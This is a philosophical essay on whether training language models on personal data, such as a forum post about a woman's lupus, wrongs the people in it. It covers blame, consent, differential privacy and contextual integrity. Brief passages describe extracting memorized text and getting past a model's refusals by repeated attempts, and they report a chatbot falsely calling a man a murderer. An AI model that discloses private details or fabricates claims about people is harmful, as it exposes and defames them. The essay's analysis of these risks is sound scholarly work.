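Some philosophers also deny that only people can deserve blame. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the human driver, cares only about profit. He finds someone lying in a dark lane, and because nobody is watching and stopping would take time, he drives over the person. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit, does the same for the same reason. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that if Travis is blameworthy, so is Tesber.

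They rely on a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which an agent is blameworthy if a lack of desire for what is right explains its bad conduct. On the same theory, wanting something means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. A taxi that learned to drive by getting a signal whenever profit rose therefore wants profit, but it has no desire to avoid killing people. They think this missing desire explains what the taxi did, because its designers could easily have given it one and it would then have stopped.

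Hakli and Mäkelä object that engineers gave the system its character, so it is like a person who has been manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if a neuroscientist had made him that way. They defend only a limited kind of blame, which consists of judging the system ruthless and disapproving of what it did, without punishing it or expecting it to justify itself. Altehenger and Menges (2024) add that blaming AI systems can still serve many of the purposes of blaming people, such as protesting against a cruel act by expressing disapproval of it.

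If they are right, a chatbot that hands out the woman's address might count as callous, since its developers could have trained it to protect her. That would weaken Bozenhard's contrast between people and models, but it would not support the developers' comparison with the nurse, because the callousness would lie in giving out the address, long after training. The nurse also chose to open the forum and read to the end, whereas a model in training processes whatever its developers supply. Altehenger and colleagues also accept that a system's designers and users may be blameworthy along with it.

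### The people behind the model

Defenders of training can accept that models have no rights and still argue that the people who build and use them do. Shoemaker's *Is AI Art Theft?* comes close to their conclusion by asking what complaint people have when a model is trained on their work. In its example, a digital artist named David Davidson finds that an image generator trained on his pictures can produce a Valkyrie on a griffon in his style. He might complain that the generator takes his customers, that it profits from his work without paying him, or that he has lost control over what appears in his style.

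Shoemaker answers that human competitors can do all of this. Power looms also took weavers' customers. Human artists build on earlier artists' work without paying, and they can imitate Davidson's style for causes he hates. Davidson would have a better complaint if somebody passed the pictures off as his, but that depends on how a user presents them. Shoemaker considers a special right against machine training ad hoc, seeing no difference between the use itself and what human artists do. Pasquale and colleagues would point to machines' speed and low cost, which don't depend on whether the learner is a person. Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024) calls the practice labour theft, an objection based on what developers take from people rather than on what a model is.

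Shoemaker concedes one morally relevant difference. A new artist adds to the common stock of work and can produce only so much, which leaves room for others. Shoemaker compares image generators to an invasive plant, which grows in the same soil as native plants but may destroy the ecosystem. As a remedy, Shoemaker suggests much more public money for the arts rather than wider copyright.

The argument also depends on the software containing no copies of its training data. Shoemaker compares the software to a visitor's journal about the sculptures in the Louvre, which notes their heights, materials and moods and how these go together, without describing any one sculpture. The woman would have no complaint about a similar journal of a hospital ward, which might note that joint pain often accompanies a certain rash. But she could object if it included her name and phone number, and some software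 does seem to contain copies, since researchers have extracted most of a novel from a commercial chatbot. Shoemaker accepts that accurately repeating a person's words to an audience she would prefer not to reach can wrong her. The comparison with human competitors would therefore not excuse a chatbot that told the woman's employer about her lupus.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation treats AI as a tool that people use to express themselves and do research. It cites a US Federal Trade Commission warning that competition could suffer if a handful of companies controlled training data. Perault likewise argues that the freedom to learn belongs to the people who use AI. Both raise a reasonable objection to McIntyre. A government that confiscated diaries would interfere with their owners' thinking, even though diaries themselves have no freedom of thought. Similarly, restricting a model might interfere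 with the nurse's thinking if she uses it to learn about rashes.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, where someone else would recall it. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory. A model trained only on its user's own notes and letters would fit this description quite well. A public chatbot fits it badly, because its weights come mostly from pages the user has never read, about people the user has never met.

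If the woman's employer asks a chatbot about her, he is finding something out, and people are much less free to find things out than to remember them. If he asks it about lupus, he is learning something he could look up in a library, and the woman has no reason to object. The user's freedom of thought therefore supports letting developers train models that can explain diseases, but gives them little reason to train models that can identify patients.

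### Memory and one's own life

McIntyre and Bozenhard write mainly about works, whereas the woman's complaint is about her life. If she has a claim over what others learn about her, the nurse's freedom of thought answers it even better than the art student's answered the painter's. Most of anyone's memories involve other people. If the woman's husband left her, he could not remember his thirties without remembering her illness, and making him forget it would take away part of his life. The nurse knows the woman far less well, but she became the nurse she is by learning about strangers. Someone who forgot everyone else would lose most of her own history and probably much of her character. The freedom to remember other people therefore seems to be part of being a person.

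A company's product has no such protection. If the developer leaves the woman's post out of the next training run, nobody loses part of their past. The new model may be slightly worse at answering questions about lupus, which matters to its users and perhaps reduces the company's income, but businesses accept such losses whenever they obey rules about data. The company consists of people with memories of their own, but its engineers would remember just as much after deleting the file.

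The company thus can't defend itself by appealing to freedom of thought, as the nurse can. But it needs a defence only if the woman has a claim against it. Someone who justifiably overrides another person's right usually still owes them something. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard acts rightly but should pay for the door. The nurse who learned from the post to ask about joints owes the woman no payment or apology. This suggests that the woman never had a claim against that kind of learning. If so, the nurse didn't need a defence, and neither would a company whose model learned only the same general lesson.

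Freedom of thought makes more difference to what governments may do. A government would have to police minds to enforce a duty to forget, but it can order a company to delete a post from its files without doing so. Legislators can therefore restrict training for fairly modest reasons, such as reducing the risk of leaks, that could never justify restricting memory. They would still have to consider the people who use the models. A law could consistently treat the nurse and the company differently, even if neither had wronged the woman.

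### If models had interests

Models might one day have interests of their own. According to Longreads' *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024), Chalmers thinks it more than 25% likely that by 2032 people could reasonably call generative AI systems conscious. The essay points out that having some rights doesn't mean having all of them. A crested macaque, for example, has a right not to suffer cruelty but cannot own property. A conscious model might similarly have a claim against suffering without having freedom of thought.

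If models did have freedom of thought, developers would find their practices harder to defend. Of the three rights that McCarthy-Jones distinguishes, unlearning might violate the right against manipulation, and extracting memorized text might violate the right not to reveal one's thoughts. Training also shapes whatever thoughts a model has. Parents and teachers shape children's minds too, but they don't own the children, copy them or sell access to them. A company that did all this to a model could hardly appeal to the model's freedom to learn to answer the woman's objection.

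The woman might lose something too, because if she asked the company to erase what the model knew about her, someone would have to weigh her request against the model's interests. But freedom of thought is absolute only for holding thoughts, not for expressing them. At most, it could give the model the nurse's freedom to remember, and the model would still have no right to tell the woman's employer what it remembered.

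### The discreet nurse and the model trained to decline

For a woman with lupus, the practical question is who will keep her illness private. A discreet nurse keeps quiet because she understands what the woman could lose, and that understanding also lets her recognise exceptions. If the woman arrives at the hospital unconscious, the nurse should tell the doctors at once that she has lupus. The nurse will also grow suspicious of a man who keeps rephrasing the same question.

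Developers can train a model to decline requests for private people's details by rewarding refusals during training. Unlike the nurse, the model won't disclose them because of drink, bribes or a grudge. Developers can also test it on a million prompts before release, which no hospital could do with a nurse. But it may decline for the wrong reasons, refusing the doctor because his question resembles the employer's. It is also more vulnerable than the nurse to repeated attempts, which add up as they do with extraction. If the model has no memory between conversations and reveals the answer once in every thousand attempts on average, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting it. A company can monitor its own service for repeated attempts, but not copies run from weights it has published.

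In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If he had slept late, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Patients trust a nurse, and she betrays them if she gossips about them. Unless Altehenger and colleagues are right about machines, people can only rely on a model's refusals, and they can trust or blame only those who built it and put it to use.

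This difference matters most after a disclosure. Suppose the nurse and the model are equally likely to reveal the woman's illness, and one of them does. If it was the nurse, the woman can ask why. She may learn that the nurse was careless, spiteful, or obeying a court order, and will resent the nurse more or less accordingly. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that adjusting resentment this way helps people make sense of harm done to them, and that AI agents can disrupt this process, adding a second harm. Holmen had this difficulty when ChatGPT falsely called him a murderer and the privacy group helping him could not determine why.

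The company can partly make up for this by explaining why it trained on the forum and what tests it ran, correcting the model, and apologising. It may be unable to explain why the model gave that answer on that day, though a nurse who blurted out a secret might not know why either. If the developer has published the model's weights and gone out of business, the woman can still blame whoever typed the prompt, but she may never find out who that was.

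## Whether training that reveals nothing can still wrong someone

Most of the woman's complaints so far concern what a model might output. Suppose instead that a company trains a model on the support forum, and the model never recites her post, never helps anyone infer her illness and never says anything false about her. Nobody at the company reads the post. Any complaint she still has must be that the company used her words at all. If she has none, then anything wrong with training on properly obtained personal data comes from the risk of what happens later.

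No ordinary model is certain to behave this well, but there is a way to measure how close a training procedure comes.

### A limit on one person's influence

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who helped to invent *differential privacy*, explains its purpose with a parable in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011). A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of Mary, a smoker. The finding harms her whether or not she took part in the study, but it also helps her, because she joins a programme to quit. Differential privacy aims to protect Mary from any extra harm caused by including her data, but not from the effects of the finding itself.

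Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. Let *M* be a training procedure, *D* a set of records that includes the woman's, and *D*′ the same set without it. The procedure is differentially private, with limits ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. *S* can be anything the woman fears, such as a model that gives her employer her diagnosis. Including her record can multiply the probability of that result by at most *e*^ε, plus δ. The δ allows for rare results that break the limit, and it has to be tiny. A clinic that published the file of one patient picked at random from a thousand would satisfy the definition with ε at zero and δ at 0.001.

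The factor *e*^ε grows quickly, from about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 to about 7.4 when ε is 2 and about 3,000 when ε is 8. How much protection this gives depends on how likely the result was anyway. A program guessing a ten-digit phone number at random has one chance in ten billion, and multiplying that by 3,000 raises it only to about one in 3.4 million. The protection can be much weaker for a yes-or-no secret. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the notes of its lupus patients, and the employer thinks there is a 1% chance that the woman is one of them. By Bayes' rule, studying the model can multiply his odds by at most *e*^ε (leaving δ aside). His 1% could rise to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, 6.9% when it is 2, and 97% when it is 8. These are worst-case limits, and real attackers usually learn much less.

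Setting both ε and δ to zero would protect her completely, but the model would learn nothing. The company could replace every record, one at a time, without changing the probability of any result. A useful model must therefore depend a little on each person. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question.

### What private training has achieved

The usual method calculates how far each example would push the model's weights during gradient descent, shrinks any push above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. A pattern shared by thousands of examples survives because their pushes add up, but the noise tends to drown out anything that only one example contains.

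In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has a billion weights and was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training data contained 13 trillion tokens, ε was at most 2, and δ was about one in nine billion. Each training step combined about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and added noise about 0.6 times the largest effect that one sequence could have on the step. Google's researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages. They detected no memorization, even counting near-matches, whereas every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way had memorized some text.

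The protection made the model less capable. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the release, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2.

Private training can also make models less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for the non-private model of the same size. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, although its training ended before the Wikipedia articles existed. The private models stated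 falsehoods instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. Private training might therefore protect the woman from a leak without helping someone like Holmen, who complained about a fabricated claim.

### One record and a repeated fact

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record, and developers choose what counts as a record. VaultGemma's developers chose a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Their training data could include the same document up to seven times, and they counted each copy separately. If *k* records contain the same secret, the limit on how much they can change the probability of an output rises to a factor of *e*^(*k*ε). With ε at 2, seven copies allow a factor of *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method protects one prompt, so a person who contributes several gets a weaker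 guarantee.

A developer could treat everything one user wrote as a single record, but this would not cover what other people write about her. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves the divorce in Bob's messages. The woman's sister might mention the lupus on a family blog. Repeating a secret doesn't make it less sensitive, either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents, for a year before publishing anything.

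Brown and colleagues say the guarantee would ideally cover each secret, however many people mention it. But someone would then have to decide where each secret begins and ends, a judgment that differential privacy was designed to avoid. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data with differential privacy, also acknowledges that a secret may leak even when the guarantee covers everything a user wrote.

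Experiments suggest that the protection often extends well beyond the guarantee. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) gave four small models further training on data in which they had planted email addresses and phone numbers, repeating each between one and 50 times. After ordinary training, their attacks on two of the models recovered at least half of the details that appeared ten times. With ε at 5, the attacks recovered none from any of the four, even those that appeared 50 times. The formal limit for 50 copies is a factor of *e*²⁵⁰, which rules out nothing. But Noor and colleagues repeated each detail in identical text, whereas friends discussing a divorce word it differently each time. Better attacks might also have recovered something.

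Ramesh and colleagues found the same effect when they trained GPT-2 on harmless invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times. A procedure that keeps a model from learning a repeated phone number may also make it hard for the model to learn a repeated capital city.

Private training roughly matches the narrower version of premise 1, because it keeps mostly general patterns and suppresses particular facts. But it may keep a private fact that many people mention, such as a woman's illness that her whole village discusses. It would also probably discard a lesson that could help others if the lesson came from only one person, such as a doctor's only patient with a rare disease.

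### Access and control

Suppose the company protects every mention of the woman, including those by her sister, so well that nobody could learn anything about her from the model. Philosophers disagree about whether she could still have lost some privacy.

On the *access account*, a person loses privacy only when someone sees or learns something about her. On the *control account*, privacy is control over information about oneself, so she can lose it before anyone looks. The classic statement of this view is Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which defines privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others receive information about them.

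Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, applies both accounts to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting vast amounts of internet data. The agencies invaded the privacy of everyone whose messages they took if the control account is right, but of far fewer people if the access account is right. Macnish defends the access account, but he doesn't conclude that taking control of people's information is harmless, partly because it makes access more likely.

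Suppose the woman leaves her diary on a train, and a stranger hands it in unopened an hour later. She had no control over who read it during that hour, and she was right to worry, but it seems odd to say that she lost any privacy. Some defenders of the control account have therefore revised it. In their version, people keep their privacy as long as any information that reaches others does so by their own choice. Nothing in the diary reached anyone, so the woman kept her privacy. But on the revised account, a model that passes nothing on also causes no loss of privacy, unless the company's programs count as having received the information.

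A machine that reads personal data might invade privacy in some cases. If a program read someone's email and raised her insurance premium, she could reasonably object even if no human ever learned why. But a machine that photographs envelopes to sort the mail doesn't seem to invade anybody's privacy. The insurance program acts on what it finds out about her, while the sorting machine does nothing to her. Training a model that treats her exactly as it would have without her post is closer to sorting mail.

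On Westin's version, she loses some control when the company copies her post, before training begins. If the company deletes its copies after training, she recovers nearly all of it, since nobody can extract the post from the weights. The control account therefore works better as an objection to collecting and storing personal data than to training on it. It also needs some limit, because the woman can't control what the nurse remembers either. A defender could say that she chose to let only people read her post, but that depends on what she could expect when she posted it.

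### Thomson's challenge

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people need a separate right to privacy. In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), she describes a man who keeps a picture locked in a safe, and someone who looks at it with a device that can see through the walls. The onlooker violates the owner's rights over his picture, which include deciding who may look at it. Someone who uses an amplifier to listen to a couple quarrelling quietly behind closed windows violates their right not to be listened to, which Thomson counts among people's rights over their own persons. If the couple had been shouting with the windows open, a passer-by who stopped to listen would have violated no right.

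Thomson concluded that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, each of which we can explain without mentioning privacy. She denied that anyone violates a person's rights merely by knowing something about them. She held that people have rights against certain ways of finding things out and certain uses of what someone finds.

On this view, the company did nothing wrong if it copied an open page without breaking in or deceiving anyone. Her remaining complaint would have to be that her rights exclude training itself. It is hard to see which right would do so, since the model does nothing with any fact about her.

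Thomas Scanlon replied in the same year that the rights in Thomson's cluster share a basis in people's interest in being free from certain intrusions, so that they don't have to be constantly alert for watchers and listeners. This could explain why a man who borrowed the picture in the safe could object to the onlooker too. It could also give the woman a complaint. If she knows that companies train on support forums, she may write less openly, as Justice Brennan feared people would when anyone might be recording them. A reliable guarantee would make her caution unnecessary, but she can't check ε herself. Unless someone she trusts can check it for her, she may lose the freedom to write openly even if nothing leaks.

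### Use merely as a means

Thomson's approach suggests looking for a right unrelated to secrecy. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. *AI Art is Theft*, by the philosopher Trystan Goetze, suggests that developers do this when they use artists' work without asking.

The nurse also used the woman's post for her own purposes without asking. But using something a person left behind doesn't always mean using that person. A hiker who gets home by following a stranger's footprints across a snowfield doesn't treat the stranger as a tool. The students who practised on anaesthetised women did treat them as tools, because they used the women's bodies. Reading or training on a post seems closer to following the footprints, although the woman probably cares much more about her post than the stranger does about the prints.

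The word "merely" matters too. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine. He would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble, but he pays for his coffee. The gangster has a terrible attitude, but he doesn't wrong the seller by buying coffee. A company might similarly see forum users as raw material and still, by luck or for fear of lawsuits, produce a model that reveals nothing about them. We could think badly of the company without thinking it had wronged the woman. A developer that accepts a much less capable model to protect the people in its data shows some regard for them, even if it never asked them.

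Goetze would reply that we make sure our plans for someone fit her values by seeking her consent. But Goetze accepts that artists rarely ask one another before borrowing and sees a problem in relying too heavily on consent.

### Whose labour

Goetze's main argument concerns property. It would apply even to a model that revealed nothing, because the alleged wrong happens before anyone uses the model. The argument comes from John Locke:

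1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free for all to use comes to own the result. For artists, these materials include language, ideas, stories and techniques.
3. So artists own their works.
4. Training a model on those works without permission is like stealing a farmer's grain and baking a cake with it. The thief did the baking but had no right to the grain.

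Goetze distinguishes this wrong from burglary, which leaves the owner without the painting, and from plagiarism, which takes the credit. It also differs from the exploitation Karl Marx described, in which workers sell their labour for less than the value they produce, because artists never sold AI companies anything.

Artists learn from one another's work all the time, so the argument seems to make all art theft. Goetze answers that artists accept this kind of borrowing but have never accepted mass copying for training. Goetze adds that image generators work so fast that they "suffocate" human competitors while large companies profit, and that repeatedly ignoring artists' wishes undermines their self-respect. These replies may well distinguish developers from art students, but they do so by appealing to expectations, fairness and respect, since an argument from ownership alone would apply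 equally to both.

The argument doesn't fit people who merely lived their lives in public. The woman worked on her post, so she may own the text, but her labour didn't produce her illness. If her sister had written the post, the sister would have the claim. The woman's husband wrote none of the post, though it describes his marriage too. If someone photographs a man asleep on a park bench, Locke's reasoning gives the picture to the photographer and nothing to the man. Many of the people training data describes are in the position of the husband or the man on the bench.

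If the first step were extended to say that people own their lives as well as their labour, it would forbid ordinary remembering and learning along with training. Goetze quotes the artist Karla Ortiz, who links the two when she says of her work, "that's my life. It feels like my identity."

### What teachers learn from their pupils

The woman might say instead that the company exploits her by taking unfair advantage of something she gave to help others. The usual reply is that teachers also profit from what pupils tell them. A mathematics teacher learns over thirty years which mistakes children make with fractions. She earns more as she gains experience and may write a successful textbook. She never pays the children whose mistakes taught her, and nobody thinks she exploits them.

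But pupils get something back, since each year's class benefits from what earlier classes taught their teacher. She also owes the children care and would be wrong to mock them by name in the book. The company has no such relationship with the woman. It may offer her a free chatbot, but it would do that even if she had never written anything.

It is hard to say how much the company would owe her. Suppose it earned $10 billion from a model trained on 13 trillion tokens and gave all of it to the writers, in proportion to length. A post of a thousand tokens would earn 77 cents. The unfairness to any one writer seems trivial, although the company could not have built the model without their combined writing. A tax on the company that paid for public services could address this complaint better than millions of tiny payments, but neither would address the objection of a woman who doesn't want her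 post used at any price.

### Helping to build what harms you

People may also object that a company has used their words to build something that works against them. The insurer's model for predicting lupus, for example, could be used against the patients whose posts helped train it. A translator's published work could help train the system her clients use instead of her.

Differential privacy doesn't protect against this. Like Mary, the woman would be harmed by what the model learned about people with her disease. The insurer's model would be nearly the same without her post, so her complaint can't be that including it made her worse off.

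She might still object to taking part. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) considers two arguments for universities restricting students' use of AI. One is that a university's conduct makes some harm worse, and the other is that a university should stay out of a harmful practice even if its part makes no difference. De Fine Licht rejects both as grounds for heavy restrictions, partly because a university that avoided every connection with wrongdoing could hardly do anything.

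The woman is in a different position, because she did not choose to take part and so could not be called an accomplice. She would object that the insurer had enlisted her. That objection has some force against an insurer that collected the posts in order to exclude people like her, but less in the translator's case. Human competitors may also learn from the translator's work, as Shoemaker argued about artists, so she needs a further complaint, such as that the developer broke an agreement with her or took her work improperly.

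People with lupus might reasonably want to keep their posts from the insurer but let a hospital use them to diagnose the disease earlier. Under differential privacy, one person's refusal would have almost no effect on the insurer's model. The model would change noticeably only if a great many of them refused together, or if a law barred the insurer from using their posts.

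## Consent and the expectations under which people share

Patients who would let a hospital train a model on their posts, but not an insurer, want to be asked first. One of the most common complaints about AI training is that nobody asks. The strength of this complaint depends on what consent is and when it is required.

### What consent does

By consenting, a person makes it permissible for someone else to do what would otherwise wrong her. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), points out that consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party. A guest and an intruder may come through the same door and sit in the same chair, but the householder invited only the guest. Consent counts only if the person giving it is able to decide for herself, understands roughly what she is agreeing to, and isn't acting under threat.

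Consent is an act, so a person who merely wouldn't mind something has not consented to it. If a neighbour takes a man's ladder without asking, he has taken it without permission, even if the man would have been happy to lend it and forgives him at once. Several things that people call consent are closer to guessing that someone would agree than to getting their permission.

*Tacit consent* is consent through silence or conduct. John Locke thought that even someone traveling on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Silence does sometimes count as consent. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on a different day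 and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they know that he is asking, have time to answer, can object easily, and would lose little by objecting.

An *opt-out* treats people as willing unless they say otherwise, so it produces consent only under conditions like these. The woman with lupus wrote her post years ago and no longer visits the forum. If the company announces on its own website that forum users may object by the end of the month, her silence is no more a sign of consent than that of a board member who was on holiday when the chairman spoke. A company that relies on an opt-out has therefore usually not obtained consent, though opt-outs can still be worth having because they let the people who care most protect themselves.

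*Hypothetical consent* is what someone would have agreed to if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, nobody can hold him to that price on Wednesday. Surgeons, however, act on what an unconscious patient would want, because they can't ask her and waiting might kill her. An AI company that can't reach someone who wrote a post can leave it out of the training data, and the writer will be no worse off.

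### Why "nobody consented" is not enough

Neither the nurse nor anyone else who read the post asked for the woman's consent. If lack of consent were enough to make training wrong, what they did would be wrong too. A visitor needs the householder's consent to enter a house but not to look at it from the road, because the householder has a right to control only who enters. The company's lack of permission therefore matters only if training does something that people have a right to control, and an objector has to show that it does. Medical students who practised on anaesthetised women clearly needed consent, because they were touching the women's bodies.

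Posting on an open forum invites human readers, so a critic might say the woman consented to the nurse. That consent may explain why the nurse can read the post, but not why she can learn from it. Suppose the woman had added, "Nurses may read this but may not become better nurses because of it." A nurse who then asked patients about their joints would have ignored a strange request, but she would hardly have wronged anyone. If the woman can't forbid that kind of learning, her permission isn't what makes it acceptable. But if she had written, "Please don't repeat this with my name," a nurse who did so would wrong her. The woman has a say over who finds out that she is ill, but little or no say over what people learn about the illness.

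A request that the company's product not repeat her story under her name would carry the same authority. A request that the company not train on the post at all is harder, and the two sides disagree about whether she can make it binding. Someone who objects only that she never agreed to training assumes that she can.

### Where information is supposed to go

*Contextual integrity*, the theory of privacy in the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010), is the best-known attempt to draw the missing line. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. A setting is a sphere of social life with its own roles and purposes, such as medicine, education or friendship. Five parameters describe any flow: the *subject*, whom the information is about; the *sender*; the *recipient*; the *information type*; and the *transmission principle*,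 the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, for payment or under a court order.

A patient who describes his symptoms to a doctor so that she can treat him follows the norms of medicine. If the doctor sells the same facts to an insurer, she violates his privacy because the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, though the subject and the type of information have not. The theory can be applied to the woman's post too.

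| | The nurse reads the post | The company trains on it | The employer gets it from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman and, in part, her husband | The same | The same |
| Sender | The woman, through the forum | The forum, or an archive such as Common Crawl | The company |
| Recipient | A stranger interested in the illness | A company and its programs | The person she most wanted to keep it from |
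| Information type | An illness and a marriage under strain | The same | The same |
| Transmission principle | Visitors may read, to find or give help | Copying in bulk for a commercial product | An answer to anyone with an account |

The subject and the type of information are the same in every column, but the recipient and the terms differ. If privacy depended only on whether the facts were secret or sensitive, there would be no privacy difference between the nurse and the company.

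The nurse's reading doesn't fully fit the forum's norms. She isn't a patient, and some support groups admit only patients. If the forum had stated that rule at the top of the page and she had read on, she would have broken its norms with no AI involved. On an open forum, though, most writers would expect some relatives, students and nurses to read their posts.

The employer's question to the chatbot clearly breaks the norms, but it is harder to say whether training does. A company has copied the post on terms that nobody in the forum had in mind, and Nissenbaum's theory favours established norms by default. But the flow of information that breaks those norms is the copying from the forum to the company. If the company then deletes its copies, and the model contains nothing that anyone could trace to the woman, training has not passed information about her to anyone.

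Suppose the forum's operator trained the model on its own computers and released only weights that revealed nothing. Nobody new would have received the post. Some members would still object to how the operator used the information, because they wrote to help one another and not to supply raw material. Contextual integrity is a theory about where information goes, so it applies less well to that objection. Like the view of privacy as control, it supports objections to collecting and leaking the post better than it supports an objection to training itself.

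### Public and meant for the public

Brown and colleagues applied Nissenbaum's theory to language models in 2022. They distinguish text that is publicly available from text that its writer intended for the public. Some people post a stranger's private details to hurt him, and others post openly but expect only their acquaintances to read what they write. A phone number is sensitive if it belongs to a private person but not if it belongs to a business. In one of their examples, Bob texts a support line during a mental health crisis. The counsellor may tell the emergency services if Bob is in danger, but otherwise may tell nobody.

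People use knowledge from outside a conversation to judge who it was meant for, and Brown and colleagues thought that a program reading only the text could not make that judgement. Models have become much better at it since 2022. This doesn't help during training, because gradient descent fits a model to whatever text it is given, but a developer could now have a capable model read each page beforehand and discard those whose writers probably had a small audience in mind.

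Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that people explicitly intended for fully public use, now and in the future. They argue that a model anyone can use makes its training text more public than its writers intended. That is true of passages that users can extract but doubtful for the rest, and the nurse reads plenty of text that its writers never meant for the whole world. Their rule also depends on the writer's intentions, when the person at risk may be somebody else. It would allow training on a sister's published memoir about the woman's illness, because the sister wanted everyone to read it.

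A flow can also be appropriate without anyone's consent, as when the nurse warns an unconscious woman's doctors about her lupus, or inappropriate despite consent, as when an employer makes staff sign over their medical records to keep their jobs. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) criticises researchers who turn Nissenbaum's theory into a way of enforcing consent, because she treats consent as just one possible transmission principle.

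One review examined nine projects that had used the theory of contextual integrity to test chatbots and AI agents. The theory defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, and the reviewers judged that only one project kept to that definition. The others treated privacy as stopping private data from leaking, sharing as little as possible, or obeying the law. But privacy sometimes requires sharing information, and obeying the law doesn't guarantee following the norms. Someone may legally photograph a stranger on a train and still violate his privacy.

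Their most important complaint here is that researchers stop once they have found a broken norm. In Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information that breaks a norm may still be legitimate. To judge it, we ask first who gains and who loses, then how the flow affects values such as fairness and democracy, and finally whether it serves or damages the purposes of the setting the information came from.

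If a model were trained on the support forum, the losers would include any members whose details got out, and the winners would include the company and the many people who get better answers about rashes. Training would be less fair if the company kept all the gains. The forum exists so that ill people can help each other, and a model that explained lupus well would serve that purpose. Training would undermine that purpose if it led members to hold back the embarrassing details that help other patients most. These considerations don't make training on such a forum always wrong, and researchers could study how many members would hold back.

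### When norms change

If the line depends on norms, it can move as they change. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote their article on privacy partly in alarm at "instantaneous photographs", but few people today mind appearing in the background of a tourist's picture. Defenders of AI training can argue that objections to it will likewise fade as people get used to it.

To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to hold someone to it. A commuter may expect her train to be late and still expect the railway to run on time. Similarly, people who have heard that companies train on everything may predict it without approving of it. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed 1,506 American adults about marketers' use of their data and found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had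 little. If a norm has changed because people gave up, the change isn't good evidence that they now approve.

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and Nissenbaum's three steps are a way to tell whether they have. Photography gave ordinary people pictures of their own families, and most of them took it up. If the benefits of chatbots are shared as widely, and leaks are rare, people may come to accept training in the second sense too. The woman would then have a weaker complaint about posts she wrote after that.

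Her old post is different, because a later norm can't change what she was entitled to rely on when she wrote it. A similar change happened on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. In the early 1990s, its messages usually vanished from the servers within weeks. In 1995 a company called Deja News began to archive them and let anyone search the archive. Writers could mark new messages to keep them out, but that didn't help people who had stopped posting years earlier or had never heard of the archive.

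Whether people accept a use of their data depends on who is using it and why. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for a 2018 paper and found that few had known that researchers study public tweets. Most thought researchers should not do so without permission, but their answers depended on who was doing the study and what it was about. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum likewise found, in *Measuring Privacy* (2016), that people's views about sharing even "sensitive" information depended heavily on who would receive it and why. Surveys that ask only whether companies should train on personal data therefore leave out details that strongly affect people's answers.

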